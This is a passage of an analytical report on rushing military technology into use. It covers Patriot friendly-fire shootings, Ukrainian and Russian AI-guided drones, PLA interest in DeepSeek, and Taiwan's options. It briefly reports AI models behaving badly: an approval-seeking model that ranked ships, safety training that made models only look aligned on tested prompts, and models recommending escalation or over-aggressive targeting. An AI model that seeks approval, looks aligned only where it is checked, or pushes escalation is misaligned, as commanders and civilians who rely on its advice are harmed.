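The Patriot fix took fifteen days, compared with two years for the Mark 14, but it arrived one day too late. The barracks would have been just as exposed without a Patriot, so sending an imperfect defence was probably right. The avoidable mistake was in how the Army handled a fault it already knew about.

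### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, traces part of the cause back to 1991. The Army had originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Crews used it against Scuds because people could not react in time, and its apparent success led to unwarranted trust. By 2003 the system was no longer new, but its software still had a known weakness. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), operational tests had shown that the system sometimes mistook one kind of object for another. Developers had not fully fixed this, and crews had not learned of it in training.

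On 22 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The RAF's inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was meant to cover types from all over the world and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The aircraft's identification transponder had failed without the crew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley puts the decision time at under 10 seconds, but the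 inquiry had the battery crew's evidence and is probably the better source.

After that shooting, commanders added a human check by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. This check failed on 2 April. Central Command, which ran the war, said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each site's report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and the centre ordered a launch.

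In Hawley's account, by contrast, interference had created a false missile track, and the officer in charge only meant to get the launchers ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired a missile as soon as it was ready. With no Iraqi missile to hit, it homed in on the F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The accounts conflict on what the officer intended, but in both, people made a wrong classification more dangerous instead of correcting it.

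The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and certainly succeeded against eight. But two of the 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, and with so many of them passing so many radars, even a tiny error rate was likely to cause a few friendly-fire incidents.

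The board found that operators had been trained to trust the software, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Training since 1991 had concentrated on ballistic missiles. The Army acknowledged in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that crews had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air.

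The Air Force immediately barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, but the deeper problems persisted for years. In 2006, the Army tested new software that it had developed partly to prevent such shootings. Hawley observed that simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were "all-too-frequent". Later training taught operators to question the system's classifications, but he thought it was still too short. He had warned of these problems in 1992, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the argument.

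### What separated the good gambles from the bad

Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference: users can see failures, they report them quickly, the maker can change the design, and each failure does limited harm.

| Case | Could users see the failure? | Did reports bring quick action? | Could the maker change the design? | Harm from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 | They saw misses but not the cause | No, the bureau blamed the crews | Yes, one fault at a time | A missed ship and an exposed submarine |
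| M16 | Yes | No | Yes | A soldier without a working rifle |
| Proximity fuze | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Usually a wasted shell |
| JSTARS | Often, with engineers on board | Yes | Yes | Usually a wasted sortie |
| Patriot, 1991 | Not without recorded data | Yes, but a day too late | Yes | 28 dead |
| Patriot, 2003 | No, the display showed a hostile missile | No, despite earlier warnings | Partly, since training was also at fault | One or two dead airmen |

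Soldiers could see when their M16s jammed, but the Army still took years to correct the rifle. Correction depends on whether someone with the power to change the design believes the reports. An organisation that blames its users will hear less from them, as the Navy found. The Patriot's record in 1991 shows that a fast repair can still come too late when a single failure kills many people. Limited harm is probably the most important of the four conditions, because it allows time for the other three to take effect.

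These cases are a poor sample because people remember weapons that changed a battle or caused a scandal, while nobody investigates or writes a book about a device that soldiers tried for a month and put away. If forces rushed 100 systems into use, and 10 succeeded brilliantly, 10 ended in disaster and 80 made little difference, a historian who knew only the 20 famous ones would think that half had succeeded, when only one in ten had. The sample also leaves out disasters that testing prevented.

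The four conditions also come from cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find a pattern. A fairer test would take a random sample of rushed projects and have people score them on the conditions before learning how they turned out. Until someone does that, the conditions are reasonable guesses that fit common sense, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a new system is to succeed.

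### Which conditions a general-purpose model meets

Some of a frontier model's failures, such as code that crashes or a supply order with the wrong quantity, usually come to light. But a summary that leaves out the one important report looks just like a good summary, and an officer would have to read the originals to notice the omission. The approval-seeking model that ranked ships is even more like the Mark 14, because in both cases the test had the same fault as the thing it was testing.

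Reports of faults could reach developers quickly from GenAI.mil, which has millions of users on one portal. Reports from classified networks may be slower, because a developer's engineers may lack permission to see what went wrong. JSTARS avoided that problem because its engineers were on board. Officers may also keep quiet about faults if they fear being seen as blocking progress, and submarine captains had similar reasons to keep quiet about the Mark 14 torpedo.

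Developers can change a frontier model quickly, but they cannot be as sure that the repair worked. GAO's auditors could find the faulty instructions by reading the Patriot's program. A frontier model learns its behaviour from data and may have trillions of numerical parameters, which engineers cannot simply read to find a fault, as CNAS explains. In one experiment CNAS describes, standard safety training made models look aligned on prompts like those in the training but left them misaligned on other tasks. A force could mistake such a partial repair for a complete one, as crews did each time they removed one of the Mark 14's faults.

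The harm from a failure depends on the task, and the harm from a bad draft is much like that from a dud fuze. But thousands of staff may rely on the same model, so one fault can produce the same mistake in many headquarters. If those headquarters compare answers, the agreement may make them more confident without good reason, as happened with the two Patriot batteries and their command centre.

A general-purpose model therefore comes close to meeting all four conditions when it does coding, translation or supply work that someone checks. It falls short when it chooses targets or acts alone as an agent in enemy networks, because the potential harm isn't limited and failures often aren't visible. The Patriot's history supports the earlier worry that people who learn to trust a system at one task will also trust it at another.

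## Ukraine as a model of fast AI adoption in combat

Hegseth cites Ukraine as the reason the United States needs an Autonomous Warfare Command, and other advocates of faster fielding use the same example. Ukraine is a better test than a single torpedo or rifle because, since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, many small companies there have repeatedly put AI into weapons, tried it in combat and changed it. But nearly all of that AI is narrow software that recognises objects in video or steers a drone, and the conditions that allowed quick changes would be hard to reproduce around Taiwan.

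### How a new function reaches the front

The best-documented case is terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last few hundred metres to its target. Ukraine's most common strike weapon is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its nose. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control just before impact. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that frontline operators put the success rate of missions with cheap FPV drones at only 10 to 15%.

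Small companies built the remedy, including The Fourth Law, whose founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, previously sold pet cameras. It makes a $50 to $100 module with a camera and a small computer that fits common FPV drones. Ukrainian developers often start from open-source vision software and train small models on small sets of images. These models run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly.

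The pilot flies as usual until a target appears in the video, then flips a switch, and the software draws a box around the target. One algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a version in which the software takes over for the last 500 metres, so the pilot can hand over control before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer.

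Units try such modules in combat and send the makers footage and pilots' complaints. The Defence Ministry can also let companies train their models on selected military footage in a protected environment. Makers have to retrain their models often because Russian forces keep changing their camouflage and decoys. The ministry registers modules as standard items so that Ukraine's forces can buy them in bulk. In 2024 the forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine built that year.

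CSIS reports that fitting ZIR, a target-recognition kit, to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month. Admirers of this process often say that new versions arrive within weeks, which is plausible for software but is not a measured average. New aircraft take much longer. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine a drone that Russian jammers easily defeated, and its staff made more than 30 visits between 2022 and 2024 while developing a better one.

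### Delta

Delta is the software that Ukrainian forces use to see the battlefield and coordinate their drones. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that as soldiers asked for more features, Delta's developers added secure messaging, friend-or-foe identification, live video with AI analysis, and a way to keep drones out of each other's path. Delta now combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with sightings that civilians send through a chatbot. Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* reports that the centre developing Delta also makes Avengers, an AI platform that detects enemy equipment.

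Soldiers used Delta in the defence of Kyiv in 2022, before it was officially approved. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates its transfer to the Defence Ministry to 2023 and its formal adoption to August 2024. The minister later ordered its use at every level of the forces. By then it had passed an information-security check, according to the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*.

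Ukraine thus fielded Delta well before it finished approving the system, which supports the case for speed. But Delta's developers had been working with soldiers for six years before the full-scale invasion. A country that began building such a system only after a war started would not have those years of preparation.

### What the numbers measure

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in 2026. The deputy head of Russia's drone branch gave a similar figure for his own forces, "up to 80 percent" of fire missions. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put the share at over 95% in September 2026. Both men had reasons to favour a high number, the officer because of his post and Fedorov because he was calling for an "Army of Robots". These figures also count all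 drones, including the many that people steer all the way to the target.

An FPV strike still takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. Automatic guidance makes pilots easier to train, but the strike still needs the rest of the team. Soldiers can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS.

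The most quoted claim is that AI guidance raises drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although its ranges imply a 3.5- to 8-fold one. For highly skilled pilots, who hit 30–50% of the time without guidance, the improvement would be only 1.4- to 2.7-fold. The numbers come from interviews, and CSIS says several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of its interviewees make these systems. A proper trial would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to the same pilots in the same sector and count the hits.

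The module would be worth buying even if the true gain in hit rate were far smaller. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100, each hit costs the same at an 18% hit rate with the module as at 15% without it, so any larger improvement saves money. The exact hit rate matters much more for an expensive weapon, or for one that can do serious harm when it misses.

### The V2U and Russia's answer to Delta

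Russia has gone further than Ukraine in letting drones choose targets. Its V2U attack drone carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres. According to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U's ability to search for and select targets with AI as its key feature. The drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated the claims about its autonomy as unconfirmed.

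The strongest evidence since then comes from captured drones. Early Russian V2Us let an operator take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but the ones from October and November had no means of communication. No operator could have picked the later drones' targets during flight. These drones also carried enough computing power to run image-recognition software, so they probably chose their own targets within an area that people had picked.

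The evidence for more advanced behaviour is weaker. In May 2025, a group of seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS interprets this as a group decision by the drones, but V2Us still had modems then, so an operator may have redirected them. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise each other by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from photographs.

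Even CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous these drones are. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The disagreement is partly about definitions.

Russia uses a simpler system in much larger numbers. The Molniya is a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers designed it in garage workshops, and the state paid to mass-produce it after it had worked in combat. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, which are far more expensive. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic terminal guidance, which follows a moving shape that stands out from its background but does not classify the shape.

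Russia's equivalents of Delta came later. In early 2025 Russian military scholars thought their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in managing drones, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Civilian developers had already produced Glaz/Groza, which turns a drone operator's click on a target into firing data for artillery and cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. In August 2025 the Defence Ministry announced Svod, a broader system for battlefield awareness, and planned to start field trials that autumn. An earlier official attempt had failed because its data links were unreliable and easy to jam. On both sides, the tools that spread fastest were those developed from the needs of frontline units.

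### Narrow AI and language models

The AI in these drones has little in common with the frontier models on GenAI.mil. Azhnyuk told NPR that his software was "very different" from the AI that powers Claude. A guidance model handles one kind of input and does one job, so its makers can test it by watching whether the drone follows its target.

There is much less evidence about language models in this war. Ukraine uses a tool called Griselda to extract intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. According to CSIS, AI does 99% of the work people used to do in this kind of audio and text analysis. That figure doesn't show how often the AI misses something important, and text-analysis software is not always a large language model.

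On the Russian side, military assessments place image and audio processing at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, and language processing at levels 1 to 3. Russian developers are adapting openly available models such as Mistral, Qwen and Llama, but mostly as experiments. The public record through 2026 contains no Ukrainian language-model programme with results comparable to those of drone guidance. Secret programmes may exist, but outsiders cannot learn from their results.

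Ukraine's experience is useful evidence of how fast a force can improve drone guidance, but it offers very little evidence about whether a force could improve a frontier model the same way. When a guided drone misses, the pilot often sees it on video within seconds, but an omission from a model's summary is much harder to notice.

### Known errors and human control

Some documented failures are ordinary. Fog, rain and snow blind cameras, and decoys fool both people and software. Ukrainian jamming frequently disrupts Ukraine's own drones, according to the commander of its unmanned forces. Russian forces adopted AlpineQuest, a hiking app, as a battlefield map before anyone had secured it, and in early 2025 a version with hidden spyware spread among them and passed on their locations and files.

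In the most serious case in Ukraine, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators believe its operators sent it to the area and it then picked its own target, most likely some propane tanks, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. If they are right, the software may have worked exactly as intended, since its makers had trained it to recognise and hit such tanks, and better recognition would not have saved anyone. A person watching the video might have seen the civilians, but might not have called off the attack.

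Ukraine's main safeguard is that a person selects the target. The Fourth Law also tests its drones every day on a field outside Kyiv. But Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and in practice human control depends on how the software works and what units allow. Once the video link fails, the pilot can no longer stop a drone that has locked on. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so a civilian car has little time to pull up beside the target. A V2U flying 40 to 60 kilometres at that speed, though, would be out of human control for 24 to 36 minutes.

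Ukraine has also used weapons that rely on an earlier human decision. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, it used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases. Operators selected the targets, but a drone that lost its signal could follow a planned route and set off its warhead when it recognised its target. A mistake would have put few civilians at risk because the targets were on military airfields.

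Neither side appears to publish how often its guided drones hit the wrong target. Makers and soldiers are glad to report successful hits, but strikes on friendly troops or civilians are embarrassing and often hard to investigate near the front. The small number of known errors on the Ukrainian side is therefore only weak evidence that errors are rare.

### Differences around Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could leave less time for updates than the war in Ukraine has. If makers released a new version every month, Ukraine could have had more than 50 between the invasion and the autumn of 2026, while a six-week battle over a landing would leave time for one. Under the hellscape plan, thousands of drones might attack within days, which would produce plenty of data but leave engineers little time to use it. A long blockade would give them more time.

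Ukrainian companies have made most of their progress with aerial drones over land. CSIS lists extending AI navigation to sea and undersea drones as a major unsolved problem. Drones that navigate by matching terrain photographs have nothing to match over open water. Distance also makes it harder for a person to choose the target. A drone with a range of 100 nautical miles, the minimum Keating considered useful in the Pacific, would take almost two hours to fly that far at 100 km/h, and a ship making 15 knots would move nearly 28 nautical miles in that time. If jamming cuts the link on the way, software has to find the ship again among ferries and freighters.

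Ukraine has fought well at sea, and its Defence Ministry partly credits Delta for operations against the Black Sea Fleet. This record is encouraging for Taiwan's plans for drone boats, but less encouraging for boats that choose their own targets.

Ukrainian developers have years of combat footage of Russian vehicles. Taiwan and the United States have only peacetime pictures of Chinese warships, which would use smoke, decoys and jamming in a war. CSIS advises countries without battlefield data to build suitable datasets well in advance. Some of that work could start now, such as photographing ferries in bad weather and from the angles at which a drone would approach.

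A lost FPV drone wastes a few hundred dollars and perhaps an opportunity, so Ukrainian makers can tolerate frequent failures. A long-range drone costs far more, and hitting a neutral ship by mistake could widen a Taiwan war.

Ukraine has land borders with friendly countries, so parts, engineers and whole drones can keep arriving. Even so, it ordered more than 200 reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI, which could then build only 120 a year. Under a blockade, Taiwan would have to rely largely on its own factories and stored parts. Ukraine also got permission to host Delta in a cloud outside the country to protect it from Russian cyberattacks, as The Kyiv Independent's *Government introduces NATO-standard Delta management defense system* reports. Taiwan could do the same, but unless it also kept working copies on the island, it would lose access if China cut its undersea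 cables and jammed its satellite links.

American analysts in Hawaii or Maryland would have none of these supply problems, and developers could send them a new model overnight. But faster delivery would not help anyone find the model's mistakes sooner.

### Whether Ukraine proves that speed is safe enough

Azhnyuk argues for fast adoption. He told NPR that Russia is using the same technology, and that if Ukraine refuses to let AI make decisions in its defence while Russia uses it to attack, "we've lost". He added that if Ukraine loses, there will be no way to argue about the ethics of AI. There is real evidence for his argument. Ukraine quickly put guidance modules into combat, people still chose the targets in most cases, and there is no public record of a module causing a disaster. Waiting for perfect software would have meant sending soldiers to do more of the work that drones now do.

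Much of this is persuasive, but it supports fast fielding of a particular kind of software. Terminal guidance steers a drone carrying a small explosive for a matter of seconds, after a person has chosen the target. Ukrainian experts are more cautious about systems that act alone for longer. One said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that if a drone flew 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians. The Zaporizhzhia strike is also a warning, because Russia developed its drones by testing them quickly in combat, much as Ukraine did, with fewer limits on what they could do alone. This made the weapons more effective but no safer for civilians, because the people running the process were not trying to protect civilians.

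CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also urges the United States to move quickly, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". But it recommends starting with training and exercises, where American forces control the conditions, and assessing how systems fail as they get more autonomy. This suits Taiwan better than copying Ukraine's wartime methods, because there may be time for only one or two rounds of improvements to the systems once fighting starts. Doing this work before a war would also give people time to learn which tasks they should not hand over to AI at all.

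## What China and Taiwan would be pushed to field

Ukraine and Russia have spent years testing their software in combat. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and Taiwan's forces have not fought a major battle since the fighting over Kinmen island in 1958. Both would enter a war with AI they had tried only in exercises, if at all.

### The PLA's reasons to hurry

Few serving Chinese officers have seen combat. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced an investigation of one who had, General Zhang Youxia, then China's most senior uniformed officer. A model trained on thousands of simulated battles may look like a substitute for combat experience, even though the people who wrote the simulations have not fought a war like one over Taiwan.

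Chinese leaders also distrust their officers' judgment. For about a decade, military media have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think this distrust partly explains the PLA's interest in decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends military decisions that a person formally makes. Their paper, *China's Military AI Wish List*, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published to suppliers in 2023 and 2024.

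PLA doctrine also highly values speed. Chinese planners hope to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, headquarters and communications that hold its forces together, and they want AI to find the weak points and speed up decisions. Around Taiwan, that means finding American ships and submarines. Many of the requests were for software that tracks vessels by combining data from several kinds of sensor, or that detects submarines in sonar data.

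China's state defence companies have struggled to develop this technology, so the PLA has turned to civilian firms. State companies and research institutes still lead in AI contracts overall, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. But Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese family of language models. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi computer maker whose machines run mainly on Huawei chips. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a PLA unit can start using one without the developer's help.

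### Requests, experiments and systems in use

Most of the public evidence concerns what the PLA wanted to buy. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes several requests that named DeepSeek. In August 2025 one unit wanted it for translation, document drafting, image comparison and flight path analysis. Another buyer wanted it in a command system for a group of uncrewed vehicles. A PLA laboratory asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips, which are under US export controls, for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models.

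Two committees of the US House of Representatives published more purchasing records in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), these included a January 2026 request for command-system servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Cheung and Lau found dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools within six months, while Reuters counted about a dozen in 2025 (Taiwan News, 2025). The PLA's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 50, only one notice in 90,000 mentioned DeepSeek. Actual interest is probably higher, because the site omits secret purchases and DeepSeek can be downloaded for free.

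A request does not show that anyone delivered a working product. Many of these requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think they were probably for trial purchases. Patents are even weaker evidence, since an inventor can patent a system that nobody builds. In a December 2024 patent application, a state defence institute proposed training a military language model on intercepts, satellite imagery and reports from human sources (Recorded Future, 2025). Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records but could not establish whether all the products existed (Taipei Times, 2025).

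The clearest evidence of the PLA using a language model comes from the general hospital of its Central Theatre Command, which Notebookcheck, citing Chinese media, reports is running a DeepSeek model on its own servers to recommend treatments. The PLA's use of generative AI for intelligence work may be more advanced than the public record shows, and Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* says the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for that purpose. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter China: Technosphere, claims that PLA units already use Tianji, a model from the company DataExa, for planning and intelligence analysis. This would be the most important case if true, but it lacks independent confirmation.

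Some PLA researchers train small models on the outputs of larger American ones, a technique called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on the technique (Military Times, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). Researchers at Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

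A distilled model can run on modest hardware and keep working when a communications link is cut. But it can learn the mistakes of the model it was trained to imitate, and testers who grade it against that model's answers will miss them. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may also lose the original's safeguards.

The distillation work most relevant to a Taiwan war comes from the Academy of Military Sciences. Its researchers ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines. The model is narrow AI, like that in Ukraine's drones, and the researchers did not test it against a real enemy trying to deceive it.

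### Reasons for restraint

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and political commissars share authority with commanders in its units. Party leaders want to decide for themselves when a war starts and how far it spreads, so they have good reason to dislike an AI agent that makes those choices at sea. But the same desire for control may lead leaders who distrust a ship's captain to welcome software that shows headquarters what he sees and recommends what he should do.

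The PLA may therefore adopt AI advice at headquarters sooner than it lets weapons or agents act alone. Jamming would make that arrangement hard to keep, because if headquarters lost contact with a landing force, it would have to rely on either the officers it distrusts or weapons and agents acting alone.

PLA researchers disagree about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report that some at the National University of Defense Technology praise it for running on less advanced Chinese chips. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy think R1, its reasoning model, is too big for small drones and vehicles. They consider V3 more compact, but it sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. This size comparison is confused, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size. The experts may have had a cut-down version in mind.

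Defence institutes also complained that the tests used very small samples. If a model gives no dangerous advice in 20 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. Other Chinese analysts worry about "black-box" decisions that nobody can explain afterwards. In response, DeepSeek's supporters propose measures including watermarks and stricter logins. These would help against theft and tampering, but an authorised officer with a genuine copy would still get the over-aggressive advice.

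Some Chinese scholars have warned about escalation. In 2020, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and the retired American general John Allen wrote an essay urging their governments to work together on the dangers of military AI. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that DeepSeek and Qwen have since recommended escalation fairly often in simulated crises. People in Beijing know about the risk, but the scholars who discuss it with Americans may have little influence on what the PLA buys.

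China is also short of advanced chips. A US congressional commission thinks the gap in computing power remains significant, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The shortage would make it harder to run a large model for thousands of staff at once, but a single headquarters needs only a few servers.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

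China's published position on autonomous weapons would prevent very little. In 2018 its diplomats told UN talks in Geneva that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, they gave "unacceptable" autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

1. The weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point during its task.
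3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. Russia's V2U without a radio is lethal and can't be recalled after launch, but it looks for particular kinds of target and isn't known to learn during flight, so it falls outside the class. It would meet the US Defense Department's much broader definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That definition determines which weapons need special care or approval, but it doesn't ban any.

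The Chinese paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which must stay under human control and be possible to suspend at any time. Nobody can suspend a V2U that has no radio, so it would not be acceptable, but it would not count as unacceptable either. Diplomats may have left this gap deliberately, because it lets China support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. The definition does not cover decision-support systems, even those whose recommendations officers always follow.

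### Chinese testing and approval

Outsiders know little about how the PLA would approve a frontier model for use in war. Chinese regulations that took effect in 2022 provide for performance tests, operational tests and further assessment once equipment is in service. It is unclear whether the regulations apply to a unit that downloads DeepSeek or buys a tool on a three-month contract. The PLA has not explained who could waive the tests in wartime, or whether autonomous weapons need approval from top officials, as some do in the United States.

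According to Cheung and Lau, even institutions that support DeepSeek want the PLA to verify its claimed benefits for itself, so the PLA's secrecy doesn't prove that it is careless. But the PLA publishes no failure rates for these systems, so outsiders can't check how demanding its verification is. An officer who has promised his superiors "intelligentized" warfare, the official term for war with AI, also has little reason to report that the software doesn't work.

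### Taiwan

Taiwan's military AI is mostly for drones and command systems. In 2025 its main weapons institute, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, signed an agreement with Auterion, a company whose drone software Ukraine uses. In November 2025 the cabinet proposed a special budget that would pay for 200,000 drones and included a category for AI-assisted command systems. President Lai Ching-te wants a network called T-Dome to connect radars and interceptors so that Taiwan can respond faster to incoming missiles and aircraft. The opposition, which has a majority in the legislature, held up the budget for months, so these plans show what the government wants rather than what its forces have.

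Much of what Taiwan's forces have is American. Taiwan's Patriot batteries run American software, so if another fault like the 1991 clock error appeared, Taiwanese crews would have to wait for the United States to fix it. Taiwan has also bought Altius attack drones from the American company Anduril and uses an American data link to share information between units.

Taiwan has no frontier model of its own. TAIDE, a government-sponsored model for civilian use, began as an adaptation of Meta's Llama. Taiwanese forces could use the leading American models over the internet, but they would also need a model on local servers in case China cut the island's links. That model would need open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete with China's on price and performance. Under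 a blockade, Taiwan might therefore have to choose between a weaker model and a Chinese one. It barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in early 2025.

A state that is close to defeat has the strongest reason to accept an unproven tool, because it has less to lose if the tool fails. Suppose Taiwan has a 20% chance of holding out. An untested system has a 70% chance of working, which would raise the odds to 40%, and a 30% chance of failing badly, which would lower them to 5%. Using it gives Taiwan

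0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%

which is better than 20%. For a side that already has an 80% chance of winning, the same system can add little. Suppose success would raise its odds to 85% and failure would lower them to 50%. Using the system then gives

0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50% = 74.5%

and the stronger side does better without it. The numbers are invented, but they show why Taiwan could be right to use a system that the United States would be right to reject.

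The argument depends on Taiwan's leaders knowing how close they are to defeat, which would be hard once jamming cut off many of their reports. It also leaves out harm to other countries. If a Taiwanese drone boat sank a Japanese freighter, Taiwan could lose some of the foreign support it needs to survive. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that can fail without harming anyone else, such as software that sorts radar tracks for a human crew.

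China's leaders could be in the same position. If a landing was failing and they feared for their hold on power, they might accept systems they had rejected a month earlier.

### Guesses about the other side

American analysts can read Chinese purchasing requests but rarely learn what came of them. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well any of the systems perform, yet they cite the PLA's short deadlines as a reason for the United States to speed up its own buying. They also suggest that the small budgets may mean the PLA expects many of these projects to fail, in which case the United States would be hurrying to keep up with experiments that China does not expect to work.

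Chinese developers have made it harder to judge what their models can do. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were releasing models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. This may well make the public safer, but Americans who test the released versions can't tell what the PLA might have. A cautious planner will assume that the real gap between the United States and China is smaller than public comparisons suggest, though Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief (2026) that it could be either smaller or larger.

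Chinese planners have a similar problem because they can read Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" and the Pentagon's claims that its AI portal has millions of users, but they cannot see how well the models work on classified networks. They could easily conclude that US forces already plan strikes with AI when those users are mostly filling out travel forms.

Taiwan's leaders also have to guess whether American forces and software would arrive in time. The more they doubt it, the more reason they have to field drones that can find their own targets when their communications links fail. Chinese commanders who expect to face such drones would want defences that fire faster than a person can approve each shot.

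## Whether the senior review of autonomous weapons would hold

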